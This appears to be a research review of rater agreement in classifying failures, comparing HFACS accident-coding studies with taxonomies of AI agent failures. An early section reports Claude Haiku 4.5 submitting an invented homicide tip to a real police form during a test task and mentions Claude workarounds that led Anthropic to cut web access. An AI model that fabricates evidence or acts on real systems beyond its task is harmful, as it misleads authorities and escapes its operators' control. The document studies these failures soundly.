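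Unwritten reasoning is probably the bigger problem for raters classifying ordinary failures, because few failed runs contain an instruction to leave anything out. If a model can solve a long mathematics problem without written steps, it may also be able to weigh a rule without mentioning it. Silence about a rule is therefore weak evidence that the agent never considered it. If an agent writes that it is not supposed to edit a directory and then edits it, "violation" is a reasonable code. If it writes nothing about permission, a rater should be reluctant to choose between mistake and violation.

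### An invented tip to the police

The difficulty also arises outside benchmarks. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes actions on real websites and systems that the company had not intended. In one case, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 was asked to generate and perform example tasks on randomly selected webpages, and it submitted an invented tip about an unsolved homicide to the police.

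The submission was hardly a slip, since filling in a form is a natural way to perform an example task on a page that contains one. A rater could call it a mistake because the model followed its instructions but treated a real police form as practice material. Another could call it a violation because inventing evidence in a murder case breaks a rule that the model could presumably have stated if asked. Even if it could have, the published description doesn't show whether the model took that rule into account during the run. Anthropic's category, submitting a sensitive form "when it should not have", fits both classifications.

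The choice of category affects the remedy. If the model mistook the form for practice material, a clear statement of which sites and actions were off limits might have prevented the submission. If it considered a rule and disregarded it, another written rule would be less likely to help. Anthropic thinks clearer tasks might have prevented some of the failures, according to *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), a Korean summary of the report. The company also points out that people give agents ambiguous tasks every day, so it relies on training and automated filters as well.

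An outsider could not tell from either code whether to expect another false tip. Rijo (2026) notes in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that Anthropic does not say how many incidents there were, how many transcripts it reviewed or what share of runs showed such behaviour.

### Poker errors that lean one way

Sorting errors by cause can also hide a strong regularity. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, had language models play Texas Hold'em poker in a simulator that compared every decision with a fixed rule. The rule uses two numbers. Equity is roughly a player's chance of winning the pot, which the simulator estimated by playing out each situation 500 times. Pot odds are the price of staying in the hand:

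pot odds = amount to call / (pot + amount to call)

The player should fold if equity is below the pot odds, raise if it exceeds them by more than 0.05, and otherwise call. For the main analysis, Claude Haiku 4.5 played 150 hands. Before each action, it had to write its equity estimate, the pot odds, the rule and its decision on separate lines.

Wang also checked whether the models' actions matched their stated decisions. The action contradicted the decision in 0.7% of cases for Haiku, 1.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 1.4% for DeepSeek-Reasoner. Slips of this kind were therefore rare. However, each action was a single word written moments after the decision, and a long sequence of tool calls leaves more room for slips.

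When a simple program instead searched the free text for phrases such as "should raise", the apparent rate of contradiction rose to 26.4% for Haiku and 22.0% for Flash-Lite. The reasoning often mentioned several possible actions, and the program picked the wrong one. Human readers would do better, but they face the same task when they infer an agent's intention from its notes.

Haiku's decisions matched the fixed rule in 62.1% of the 1,928 cases with complete labels. Of the 731 errors, 653 could be analysed, and they had three sources of similar size:

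| Source of error | Criterion | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong input | Stated equity more than 0.15 from the simulated value | 37.8% |
| Misapplied rule | Plausible inputs and the correct rule, but a decision that does not follow from them | 33.4% |
| Borderline case | Equity close to a threshold | 28.8% |

The misapplications of the rule had a dominant pattern that this table does not show. Of the 218 misapplications, all but one (99.5%) were risk-averse, meaning that the model called, checked or folded when the rule called for a raise. In one hand, the model put its equity at 0.42 and the pot odds at 0.167, so the rule required a raise with any equity above 0.217. The model restated the rule correctly and then called, citing the hand's "marginal strength" against several opponents. Most of the misapplications were not close decisions. On average, the stated equity was 0.19 above the threshold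 for raising.

Raters could easily disagree about which human category fits this failure. It resembles a slip because the model had the right rule but produced the wrong result, a violation because the model gave a reason for departing from the rule, and a mistake because that reason was a poor judgment of the situation. The direction of the error is the same under all three labels.

Wang tested whether the pattern depended on the model's hedging by telling it to apply the rule mechanically and add no caveats about the quality of its hand. Misapplications fell from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%, and agreement with the rule rose from 60.6% to 68.8%, but 96.4% of the remaining misapplications were still risk-averse. Putting the rule in the prompt without asking for the labelled lines did not reliably help. Flash-Lite followed the rule less often with it in the prompt (49.3%) than without it (55.9%),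 so an engineer who classified the errors as missing knowledge and supplied the rule would have chosen the wrong fix.

The 99.5% figure is less conclusive than it looks. Wang argues that trouble with arithmetic would have produced errors in both directions, but that depends on how often the rule called for each action, which the paper does not report. A player who fails to raise when the rule calls for it can only err by being too passive. When checking is free, the pot odds are 0, so the rule calls for a raise with any equity above 0.05. If such situations were common, most misapplications could only have been too passive. The rule is also a crude guide to poker, and departing from it may sometimes have been good play. The test of the mechanical instruction is stronger evidence, because both versions of the prompt used the same rule at the same table.

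Haiku misapplied the rule in only 11.3% of its fully labelled decisions, so the direction of an error was much easier to predict than whether one would occur. Knowing the direction is still useful, because a single instruction can counter a known bias.

DeepSeek-Reasoner's errors had a different mix of causes. Misapplied rules made up only 8.4% of its 466 analysable errors, while wrong inputs made up 51.5%, although only 62% of its responses could be included. Among its wrong inputs, about four fifths of the larger equity errors were underestimates, which also push a player towards calling or folding. A rater who recorded only causes would put many of the two models' errors in different classes and could miss that both models leaned towards caution.

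## How well incident analysts agree

Several human error codes fit the renamed account about equally well, so independent raters would probably disagree about which to choose. Accident researchers have measured such disagreement since the 1990s, often in studies of HFACS, a four-level scheme for coding accident causes. *Assessment of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)* (Ergai, 2013) collects results that range from about 35% agreement to a kappa of 0.95. Much of this range comes from differences in how researchers set up the test and what they counted as agreement.

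### Four measures of agreement

Percent agreement is the share of items that two raters label the same way. With more than two raters, researchers can average it over all pairs. It is easy to calculate, but it can be high simply because nearly every item belongs in the same category.

Cohen's kappa is for two raters and subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

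To calculate chance agreement, take the share of items that each rater put in a category, multiply the two shares, and add up the products for all the categories. Suppose two raters read 100 accident reports and decide for each one whether fatigue contributed:

| | Rater B: yes | Rater B: no |
|---|---|---|
| Rater A: yes | 1 | 3 |
| Rater A: no | 2 | 94 |

The raters agree on 95% of the reports. Rater A sees fatigue in four of the 100 reports and rater B in three, so chance agreement is 0.04 × 0.03 + 0.96 × 0.97 = 0.9324. Kappa is (0.95 − 0.9324) / (1 − 0.9324), or about 0.26. Kappa is low because the raters agree on only one of the six reports in which either of them saw fatigue.

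Fleiss's kappa is for more than two raters. It averages agreement over all pairs of raters and calculates chance agreement from how often the raters as a group used each label. Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement, and it works with any number of raters and with missing labels. In the fatigue example, both measures also come to about 0.26.

Kappa subtracts chance agreement, which is the agreement two raters would reach if they used each label as often as they do now, but on unrelated items. Some researchers object to this because trained analysts choose codes for a reason rather than guess, but kappa does not assume that anybody guesses. Raters A and B could have a careful reason for every answer and still agree on most reports because both rarely say yes. Ergai adds that two coders may reach the same label by following different guidelines, in which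 case they could well disagree on the next item.

The objection to kappa is stronger when comparing values from different studies. If fatigue were common, and the two raters both said yes to 48 reports, both said no to 47 and disagreed on the same five, agreement would still be 95%, but kappa would rise to 0.90. When Ergai checked how consistently each coder used single categories on repeated coding, some kappas were negative despite very high agreement, and the dissertation omits them as misleading. A kappa for a rare category is therefore hard to interpret without the counts.

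Researchers also disagree about what counts as a good score. In Landis and Koch's widely used guide, a kappa between 0.6 and 0.8 is "substantial". Krippendorff considers an alpha reliable only at 0.8 or above, but allows tentative conclusions from 0.667. For percent agreement, a common minimum is 70%. A score of 0.67 can therefore be described as substantial in one paper and as barely enough for a tentative conclusion in another.

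### Coding ready-made causes

Ergai asked 125 safety professionals to code 95 short statements of accident causes immediately after a two-day HFACS course. The statements came from real accidents in several industries, with five for each of the 19 HFACS categories. Coders chose one category per statement. On average, any two coders chose the same category for 68.7% of the statements, and Fleiss's kappa and alpha were both 0.67. They agreed on which of the four tiers a cause belonged to 84.8% of the time, with a kappa and alpha of 0.79. By tier, alpha was 0.82 for unsafe acts, 0.80 for preconditions, 0.80 for organisational influences and 0.73 for unsafe supervision.

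Ergai, Cohen and colleagues (2016) reported on the same experiment in a journal article, *Assessment of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)*. They concluded that the scheme is reliable but that its training and use could be improved. Shappell and Wiegmann, who developed HFACS, co-wrote the article.

Agreement varied widely between categories. Alpha was 0.82 for causes in the physical environment but only 0.56 for skill-based errors and 0.46 for decision errors. The last two categories are the closest HFACS equivalent to slips and lapses versus mistakes, so the coders had the most trouble with a distinction that many agent evaluators would like to use. On one statement, 66% of the coders chose decision error and 31% chose skill-based error, so two coders picked at random would agree on it only slightly more than half the time.

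Three of the statements turned out to contain more than one cause. In one, an external noise distracted an electrical operator, who then forgot to take readings on a transformer. Of the coders, 44% chose skill-based error, presumably for the forgotten readings, 30% chose physical environment for the noise, and 22% chose adverse mental state for the distraction. Two coders picked at random would agree about a third of the time, even though each of these labels correctly describes part of the event. Removing the three statements raised alpha for the categories only from 0.67 to 0.68.

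Several features of the test made agreement easier. Ergai had tried out the statements on ten graduate students and rewritten the ones that confused them. Each category had the same number of statements, so none was rare. The wording sometimes hinted at the category, as in the statement that a captain "chose to continue fishing despite the severe weather predictions". An investigator first had to establish that the captain knew the forecast and made a choice. The results show how well people can learn the categories, but agreement about a whole accident is likely to be lower.

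Reeves, Shappell and Boquet obtained a similar score in *Proactive Safety Management in Trauma Care*, though their data were less evenly spread across categories. Three trained analysts coded 1,137 disruptions that observers had noted during 65 trauma cases, with a kappa of 0.68. About 92% of the disruptions fell into one tier, preconditions for unsafe acts. Two analysts who each put 92% of the items in that tier at random would agree on the tier about 85% of the time, so high percent agreement would have been weak evidence of reliability here.

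### Agreeing on what did not happen

In *HFACS with an additional level of granularity* (O'Connor, 2008), 123 US naval aviators training as safety officers had a harder coding task. They used DoD-HFACS, the US Department of Defense's version of the scheme, which adds 147 detailed "nanocodes" below the categories. Each aviator worked alone on one of two real accidents and marked the nanocodes that applied. Their course included two hours of practice with the system.

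For each nanocode, O'Connor compared the variance of the raters' answers with the variance that random answers would have. With yes-or-no answers, the score is roughly (2p − 1)², where p is the share of raters who chose the code. The threshold for substantial agreement was 0.6, which requires about 89% of the raters to give the same answer. The same formula gives an agent's outcome consistency if p is its success rate.

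| | Aeroplane accident | Helicopter accident |
|---|---|---|
| Raters | 58 | 65 |
| Nanocodes that at least half the raters chose | 7 | 10 |
| Of these, nanocodes that reached 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Nanocodes that most raters rejected | 139 | 137 |
| Of these, share that reached 0.6 | 72% | 88% |

The raters agreed well on which causes were absent, but not on the causes that most of them thought were present. Codes were often easy to reject. A rater could dismiss 35 nanocodes at once if weather, technical failure and medical problems clearly played no part. The remaining codes often overlapped. For example, the definition of complacency mentions "an attitude of overconfidence", and overconfidence has its own nanocode. O'Connor thought that at least a third of the nanocodes could be removed.

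In *Evaluation of a human factors analysis and classification system* (O'Connor, Walliser and Philips, 2010), 22 military officers used DoD-HFACS to code information from an interview with somebody who had been involved in an aviation incident. Overall agreement was good, with a mean Fleiss's kappa of 0.75. However, agreement between raters reached at least 50% for only 22.5% of the selected nanocodes, compared with 84.4% of the unselected ones.

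The choice of statistic may partly explain the high average. Ergai describes it as a "free" kappa, which treats every label as equally likely by chance. For a yes-or-no code, chance agreement is then always 0.5, however rare the code is. In the fatigue example, switching to free kappa would alone raise the value from 0.26 to 0.90.

Agreement can be low even with the original 19 categories. In Olsen's study of military air traffic control, *Coding ATC incident data using HFACS* (2011), four controllers and three human factors specialists learned the scheme from a self-paced workbook and then coded findings from 14 incident reports. According to Ergai, Olsen had identified the findings beforehand, so the coders did not have to look for causes. Still, the controllers agreed on the category only 36.1% of the time, and the specialists 34.5%. Agreement on the tier was 64.8% among the controllers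 and 56.4% among the specialists. The specialists' background gave them no apparent advantage, though the sample was only seven people.

### The dispute over HFACS

*Evaluating the Reliability of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System* (Cohen, Wiegmann and Shappell, 2015) reviewed 14 papers published between 2001 and 2014. Most reported acceptable reliability. Scores were higher with more training, larger samples and fewer changes to the original scheme.

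Burnham (2017), from the US Air Force Safety Center, objected to the review in a letter to the journal. The review had listed three studies as finding DoD-HFACS reliable because of their overall scores, although the studies themselves had found agreement on the causal codes unacceptable. Eight of the 14 papers had not specifically examined reliability, and by Burnham's count five of the other six found HFACS unreliable. In October 2015, the Air Force had stopped coding two of its less serious classes of ground accident because DoD-HFACS was unreliable.

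In a reply printed with Burnham's letter, Shappell argues that nanocodes are local additions and not part of HFACS, and that it would have been wiser to cut down the 147 nanocodes than to discard the whole framework. Shappell attributes low scores in other studies to untrained coders, altered versions of the scheme, small numbers of accidents and tasks that required coders to find the causes before classifying them.

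Burnham is right about the overall scores, since raters can score highly mainly by rejecting irrelevant codes. Shappell's defence works well for the DoD-HFACS studies but less well for the air traffic study, which used the original categories and gave coders the findings. Its coders did have little training, but a small organisation that can only afford a workbook would have the same problem. Ergai's results support Shappell, but only for coders who have just taken a two-day course and receive clear, ready-made statements.

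### Three other methods of accident analysis

Analysts also show low agreement when they use methods other than HFACS. *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* (2023) compares three methods that model an accident as the product of a whole system. AcciMap places causes at different levels of the system, such as management or regulation, and draws links between them. STAMP-CAST classifies causes as failures of control or feedback, and AcciNet assigns them to a network of tasks. Thirty safety practitioners used all three methods to analyse a 2018 crash in Arizona in which an automated Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian. They worked from lists of causes that the researchers supplied, and repeated the analyses four weeks later.

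The study measured reliability with a correlation that takes account of both matching choices and matching rejections, on a scale from −1 to 1. The median correlation between analysts was 0.31 for AcciMap, 0.34 for AcciNet and 0.49 for STAMP-CAST. The average correlation between an analyst's first and second attempts was 0.47 to 0.49 for all three methods. The two sets of figures are not directly comparable because the comparison between analysts included only ten people, all with several years of experience.

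Analysts using AcciMap agreed especially poorly on how causes were connected. When one analyst placed a cause at a certain level, another typically did the same 57% of the time, but when one linked two causes, another typically drew the same link only 27% of the time. Tracing an AI agent's failure from its origin to its symptom requires drawing this kind of link.

### Why the results differ

The studies vary in several respects at once:

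| Study | Coders | Training | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ergai | 125 | Two-day course | Ready-made statements, 19 categories | 69% agreement, alpha 0.67 |
| *Coding ATC incident data using HFACS* | 7 | Workbook | Ready-made findings, 19 categories | 35% to 36% agreement |
| O'Connor | 123 | Two hours with the system | Accident scenarios, 147 nanocodes | No nanocode that at least half chose reached the threshold |
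| *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* | 30, of whom 10 for agreement between analysts | Workshops | Supplied causes, three methods | Median correlations of 0.31 to 0.49 |

The same coders' answers show more agreement when they are scored on fewer, broader categories. In Ergai's data, agreement rises from 69% to 85% when only the tier has to match, and among the air traffic controllers it rises from 36% to 65%. If one coder chooses skill-based error and another chooses decision error, they disagree about the category but agree that the cause was an unsafe act. However, an engineer can't tell from "unsafe act" whether the plan or its execution was at fault.

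Training probably matters too. O'Connor notes that coders in other HFACS studies received 10 to 16 hours of instruction, compared with two hours for the naval aviators. The size of the effect is uncertain because the studies with more training usually also had easier material. Ergai's coders retained most of what they had learned for at least two weeks. Among the 59 who repeated the test after that time, alpha between coders was 0.66 for the categories, almost the same as before.

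Percent agreement can be high on a long list of codes because raters also agree on the many codes that neither selects. Suppose two raters each select 10 of 147 nanocodes and have only three in common. They disagree about 14 codes and agree about the other 133, so percent agreement is 90%, while kappa is 0.25. A similar effect helps to explain why false alarm rates were low for all three methods in the Uber study. When two analysts put a cause at the same one of eight levels, they also score seven matching rejections.

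Analysts who have to find an accident's causes themselves can disagree about both what the causes are and how to categorize them. If two analysts each independently notice 80% of the causes, and agree on the category for 69% of those they both notice, they will both notice 64% of all causes and agree on the category of 44%. That is 46% of the causes that at least one of them noticed. Ergai cites research by Ross and colleagues that puts the typical loss of agreement from using whole reports at about 10%, which is smaller than in this illustration. Evaluators of AI agents also have to find causes before categorizing them, so the results for ready-made statements probably overstate how well they would agree.

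### Consistent coders and correct codes

Two coders may disagree because they understand a category differently, or because one of them codes inconsistently from day to day. To measure this inconsistency, researchers ask the same person to code the same material again. The 59 coders who repeated Ergai's test after two weeks chose the same category 78% of the time on average, and the same tier 90% of the time. They repeated the label "decision error" for only 63% of the statements they had first given it. Some of the disagreement between coders must therefore come from their own inconsistency, which discussing definitions may not remove.

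Analysts' agreement with their own earlier coding can be much lower over longer periods. Ergai reports a study by Olsen and Shorrock in which four air traffic staff used an Australian military version of HFACS to recode five incident reports months after first coding them. Their agreement with their earlier categories was between 36% and 46%.

Analysts can agree with each other and still be wrong. *An Attribute Agreement Method for HFACS Inter-Rater Reliability Assessment* (Cotter and Yesilbas, 2018) compared three instructor pilots' labels with their own earlier labels, with each other's and with a standard set of answers. At the end of their training, the pilots agreed with their own earlier labels 85% to 93% of the time and with the standard 78% to 83% of the time. All three agreed with each other on 72% of the items but matched the standard on only 67%, so on about 5% of the items they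 all gave the same answer and it differed from the standard. The pilots then classified 347 Air Force accident reports. In a random sample of that work, agreement between them fell to 53%, although each pilot still agreed with their own labels 79% to 93% of the time.

O'Connor used the joint judgment of two psychologists as the standard for accuracy. They selected 21 nanocodes for the aeroplane accident and 26 for the helicopter accident. The aviators matched them significantly more often than chance on only 29% of the aeroplane codes and 35% of the helicopter codes. This is poor accuracy if the psychologists were right, but another pair of experts might have selected different codes.

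Sometimes there is no single correct label. Pulkkinen, Lindholm and Nenonen (2026), in *The Effectiveness of Safety Observation Classification*, checked the labels that people at a scaffolding company had given to 1,988 safety observations, and their figures imply that about nine in ten were correct. The researchers also had Microsoft's Copilot label 100 observations using the same nine categories. It chose the same category as the original reporter in only 21 cases. In the other 79, the researchers preferred the reporter's label in 33, preferred Copilot's in 21, rejected both in five and found both acceptable in 20. For example, a part left on some stairs could reasonably count as a problem of tidiness or of blocked passageways. Such a case lowers an agreement score when the labels differ, although neither label is wrong.

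None of these studies measures whether an error would recur. Repeating the coding after two weeks tests only the coders' consistency, because each accident happened only once. If all 125 of Ergai's coders had called the operator's forgotten readings a skill-based error, their agreement on that statement would have been perfect whether the operator forgot the readings at every loud noise or only once in a career.

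## How well raters agree on agent failures

Studies of agent failures report kappas from about 0.2 to about 0.9, a range almost as wide as in the studies of HFACS, the accident-coding scheme. In both cases, the figures depend heavily on the raters' task. In the agent studies, some raters read transcripts of thousands of lines and marked every type of failure they found, while others answered a yes-or-no question about a few steps.

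### Agreement after rewriting the scheme

Several later studies use MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, or compare their own schemes with it. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, built it from more than 150 transcripts of five multi-agent systems. They started without a list of errors, described the failures they saw, and grouped them into 14 failure modes, such as step repetition, information withholding and premature termination.

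Three annotators then independently applied the first version to five transcripts, and their kappa was only 0.24. They discussed the disagreements and added, merged, split and deleted modes until they agreed on whether each mode was present in each transcript. With the revised scheme, their kappa was 0.92 on five new transcripts and 0.84 on another five. Resolving disagreements took about ten hours in total, not counting annotation.

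The reported kappa of 0.88 is the average of the last two rounds. The paper's introduction presents it as the agreement across all 15 transcripts, but the average over all three rounds would be about 0.67. Leaving out the first round is reasonable because it tested a version of the labels that the annotators then replaced. Each round also used new transcripts, so annotators weren't scored on cases they had already discussed. However, the annotators who reached 0.88 had just spent hours agreeing on what the labels meant, so a newcomer with only the written definitions might do worse. Cemri and colleagues also report a kappa of 0.79 on two systems they had not used to build the scheme, which is good evidence that the labels fit new systems, but not that new people can apply them.

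The samples were small. Five transcripts and 14 modes give 70 yes-or-no answers per annotator. If about one answer in six is "yes", the drop from 0.92 to 0.84 amounts to one or two more disagreements per pair of annotators.

MAST's annotators marked whether a failure mode occurred anywhere in a transcript. Two annotators could mark "step repetition" because of different repetitions, so a high kappa doesn't mean they would choose the same decisive step. A shared label also may not identify the cause. Cemri and colleagues give four possible causes for agents disobeying a task specification: a badly designed system, an unclear prompt, a model that fails to understand the instruction, and a model that understands it but doesn't follow it.

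In one case, a user asked ChatDev, a team of programming agents, for a standard Wordle game with a daily word, and it wrote a game with a small fixed word list. ChatDev used a fixed list again even after the researchers explicitly ruled it out. Raters could give both attempts the same label, but only the second showed that a clearer prompt was not enough to prevent the failure.

### Reviewed labels and overlapping labels

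*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal et al., 2025) recorded the location and type of each error. Annotators went through 148 transcripts one span at a time, where a span is a single logged operation such as a model or tool call. They found 841 errors and sorted them into about 20 types, including formatting errors and timeouts.

The paper describes agreement as high, but bases this on how often reviewers changed existing labels. Reviewers checked 63 transcripts and changed 5.63% of the spans in software tasks and 5.31% in general-assistant tasks. These figures cannot be converted into a kappa, because a reviewer may accept a plausible label that they would probably not have chosen independently.

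The rates also look low because only 575 of the dataset's 1,987 spans (29%) contain an error. If the 1,141 reviewed spans have the same share, about 330 of them contain errors, and the reviewers' roughly 62 changes equal nearly a fifth of that number. A third of the changes in software tasks involved "resource abuse", which covers repeated tool calls and requires reviewers to judge how many calls are too many.

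Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, started from an engineering method. Failure mode and effects analysis lists the ways a product or process can go wrong and separates weaknesses in the design from failures during operation. Their benchmark, HORIZON, has seven categories of agent failure on that model:

- During operation: environment errors, instruction errors, planning errors and the accumulation of earlier errors.
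- In the design: memory limitations, catastrophic forgetting and false assumptions.

Two experts independently labelled 40 failed transcripts, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.61. If each transcript had one label and the seven labels were about equally common, the 95% interval for that kappa would be roughly 0.44 to 0.78, so the true agreement could be mediocre or good.

The categories overlap by design, and some of the published examples show how raters could disagree. In one, a robot told to put a block into a "mismatching" bowl puts it into a matching one. A rater could reasonably label this an instruction error, because the robot ignored a key word, or a false assumption, because it assumed the more common version of the task. The example appears under both categories.

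The boundary between forgetting and memory limitations is also unclear. In the paper's examples, forgetting means that the agent ignores a constraint that is still in the model's context (the text available to it), while a memory limitation means that the constraint has dropped out. But the full definition of forgetting also includes failures caused by a limited context. Reminding the agent of the constraint may be enough to fix forgetting, whereas a memory limitation requires the software to store the constraint. A rater could tell which failure occurred from a log of exactly what the model received at that step.

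Wang, Bai and colleagues argue that overlapping labels make diagnosis more precise, because a rater can record that forgetting led to a planning error. This is useful to an engineer repairing one run but less useful for counting failures, especially since "accumulation of earlier errors" describes how an error spread and can accompany almost any other label.

### Short excerpts and single episodes

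Raters agree more often when somebody has already selected the relevant steps. *Sentry* (Ji, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes software that monitors a running agent for failures and offers advice when it detects one. To check the software's decisions, two members of the research team independently judged 200 short transcript excerpts. They first decided whether the agent needed help, without knowing whether Sentry had intervened. For excerpts with an intervention, they then judged whether the advice was helpful and, in most cases, whether the agent had recovered.

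The two raters agreed on the need for help in 94.5% of the excerpts (kappa 0.89), on recovery in 90.9% (kappa 0.82) and on helpfulness in 95.6% (kappa 0.82). This is strong agreement on practical questions, but it is little evidence of how well raters would agree on types of failure, because the audit did not ask them to choose between types.

Raters can disagree even when the question is narrow. In *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), four experts judged conversations between cooperating agents. Their Fleiss's kappa was only 0.398 for grounding, or whether agents establish shared facts before relying on them. Raters have to infer how much confirmation a conversation needed, whereas an invalid tool call produces an error message.

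Li, Bahsoon and Chen (2026), in *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, sorted 1,196 failures from the software platform GitHub and 397 from research papers into 65 types. They first cut the material into episodes that each described one failure, sometimes with its trigger or the eventual fix. A pilot gave kappas of only about 0.3 to 0.4, largely because of ambiguous boundaries between labels. Later checks between human raters, made before they settled their differences, gave better results:

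| Label | 150 GitHub failures | 80 failures from papers |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility: agent, surroundings or both | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Stage of the workflow | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| Capability involved | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Failure type | 0.65 | 0.72 |

Agreement on the long list of types was not clearly lower than on the other labels. One reason may be that bug reports often contain an engineer's own diagnosis, which raters can follow. In the same study, Li and colleagues also had a language model, DeepSeek-V3.1, review all the data. They report the model's agreement with the main human annotator separately from agreement between people.

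They also checked whether MAST had categories for the GitHub failures. They found no counterpart in MAST for 33 of 50 sampled failures when they used a general mapping between the two lists, and for 39 when they inspected each failure individually. The two methods agreed on 36 of the 50, a kappa of about 0.32. An engineer who translates old labels into a new scheme could therefore introduce many changes unrelated to the agents.

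*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) checked its taxonomy for gaps before measuring agreement. Annotators first described errors without seeing the taxonomy's labels, and 93.4% of those errors fitted one of the detailed labels. When the annotators used the labels, their agreement was 0.73 for detailed labels and 0.82 for broad ones. These are Jaccard scores, which divide the number of labels both annotators chose by the number at least one of them chose. Unlike kappa, they do not correct for chance agreement.

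### Two models as annotators

*BenchTrace* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) used two language models as the first annotators of 1,821 transcripts from six kinds of task, including text adventure games, simulated household chores and online shopping. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each marked the steps where a failure occurred, chose a failure mode and decided whether the failure was a core cause of the poor result. A human expert then resolved their disagreements over core failures.

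| Task | Average steps | Failure modes | Agreement on location (F1) | Kappa for failure mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BabyAI (grid navigation) | 106.8 | 9 | 0.525 | 0.230 |
| Jericho (text adventures) | 95.8 | 6 | 0.645 | 0.297 |
| AlfWorld (household chores) | 44.2 | 9 | 0.732 | 0.403 |
| Group travel planning | 6.5 | 4 | 0.533 | 0.433 |
| ScienceWorld (experiments) | 82.9 | 15 | 0.506 | 0.525 |
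| Bundled web shopping | 6.0 | 7 | 0.714 | 0.641 |

The kappas overstate how well the models agree, for two reasons. Both models started from the same draft, produced by simple detection rules, so any draft label that neither model changed counted as agreement. The kappas also cover only failures that both models considered core and placed in largely overlapping steps. The location score is the share of core failures that the models matched in this way, and it was little more than half in three of the six tasks.

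Huang and colleagues attribute the two lowest kappas, for BabyAI and Jericho, to more complex sets of failure modes. The number of modes doesn't support this, since ScienceWorld has 15 and a higher kappa than Jericho, which has six. Transcript length explains the low kappas somewhat better, because BabyAI and Jericho have the longest transcripts, but six tasks are too few to establish the cause.

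The two models had a low kappa for Jericho, even with a draft to start from and definitions that refer to visible behaviour. For example, a "perception error" means the agent enters the right room but never tries the correct action, while a "decision error" means it tries the action at the wrong time or on the wrong object. Applying these definitions does not require guessing what the agent intended.

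### Which figures are comparable

The next table compares these results with those of two of the HFACS studies. A dash marks an entry that does not apply or is not needed for the comparison.

| Study | Raters | Labels | Error already located? | Several labels allowed? | Taken before discussion? | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ergai (HFACS) | 125 safety professionals | 19 | Yes | No | Yes | Alpha 0.67 |
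| O'Connor (DoD-HFACS) | 123 naval aviators | 147 | No | Yes | Yes | No code that at least half chose reached the threshold |
| Cemri and colleagues (MAST) | 3 annotators | 14 | No | Yes | Yes, but after revising the scheme together | Kappa 0.24, then 0.92 and 0.84 |
| Deshpande and colleagues (TRAIL) | Reviewers of existing labels | About 20 | Yes | Yes | – | 5.3% to 5.6% of spans changed |
| Wang, Bai and colleagues (HORIZON) | 2 experts | 7 | No | Yes | Yes | Kappa 0.61 |
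| Huang and colleagues (BenchTrace) | 2 models | 4 to 15 per task | Partly, in a shared draft | One per failure | Yes | Kappa 0.23 to 0.64 |
| Ji and colleagues (Sentry) | 2 team members | 3 yes-or-no questions | Yes | – | Yes | Kappa 0.82 to 0.89 |
| Li and colleagues | Human raters | 65 | Yes | No | Yes, after a pilot | Kappa 0.65 and 0.72 |
| *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* | Human annotators | Detailed and broad | – | Yes | – | Jaccard 0.73 and 0.82 |

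The fairest comparison is between Li and colleagues' study and Ergai's, because both asked people to assign one label to each short description of a single failure. The results are nearly the same. Once somebody has isolated an agent's failure, people seem to classify it about as consistently as trained safety professionals classify the cause of an accident.

Raters in both the MAST and DoD-HFACS studies had to find the failures themselves and could mark several codes. But the aviators in the DoD-HFACS study had two hours of practice with a scheme that other people had written, whereas MAST's annotators had revised theirs together, so the gap between their results is not evidence that MAST is the better scheme. HORIZON's agreement of 0.61 may be closer to what an evaluator can expect with whole transcripts, although it comes from only two experts.

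Sentry's kappas are comparable to those for other yes-or-no judgments about short excerpts. Comparing them with the kappas for failure types would make agreement that comes from easy questions look like the result of good definitions. The table has no measure that can be fairly compared with TRAIL's revision rate.

The agent studies all used far fewer raters than Ergai's 125. With two or three raters, one person's unusual interpretation of a label can change the measured agreement considerably, and an evaluator cannot tell whether a new rater would interpret the label the same way.

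### How a model can seem to beat the humans

A model judge reads transcripts and assigns labels in place of a human rater. Researchers often test it against labels that human raters agreed on after resolving their differences. The judge can match these labels more closely than two humans working independently match each other, even if it is no more accurate than either of them.

Suppose two humans each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 90% of the time, their errors are independent, and both answers are equally common. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens in 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of cases, for a kappa of 0.64. If discussion then corrects all their errors, a model that is also right 90% of the time will match the settled labels in 90% of cases, for a kappa of 0.80. The model's kappa is higher because only its own errors lower it, while the kappa between the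 humans is lowered by the errors of both.

A fairer test would also compare each human's original labels with the settled ones. That comparison would still favour the humans slightly, because they helped settle the labels.

Differences between statistics can also mislead. The automatic labels in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* scored 0.84 for detailed labels and 0.91 for broad ones against settled human labels, compared with 0.73 and 0.82 between the annotators. But the scores for the automatic labels are F1 scores, which count each shared label twice:

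F1 = 2J / (1 + J)

Here J is the Jaccard score. The annotators' 0.73 and 0.82 convert to F1 scores of roughly 0.84 and 0.90, so the apparent advantage of the automatic labels almost disappears. Because settled labels are easier to match, the automatic labels are probably somewhat less accurate than a typical annotator's.

Two other model judges also had lower agreement than the humans. MAST's judge, OpenAI's o1, reached a kappa of 0.77 on the third round of transcripts, compared with 0.84 between the annotators. Sentry matched the settled answer on whether help was needed in 86.0% of excerpts and on recovery in 81.8%, while the two humans matched each other in 94.5% and 90.9%.

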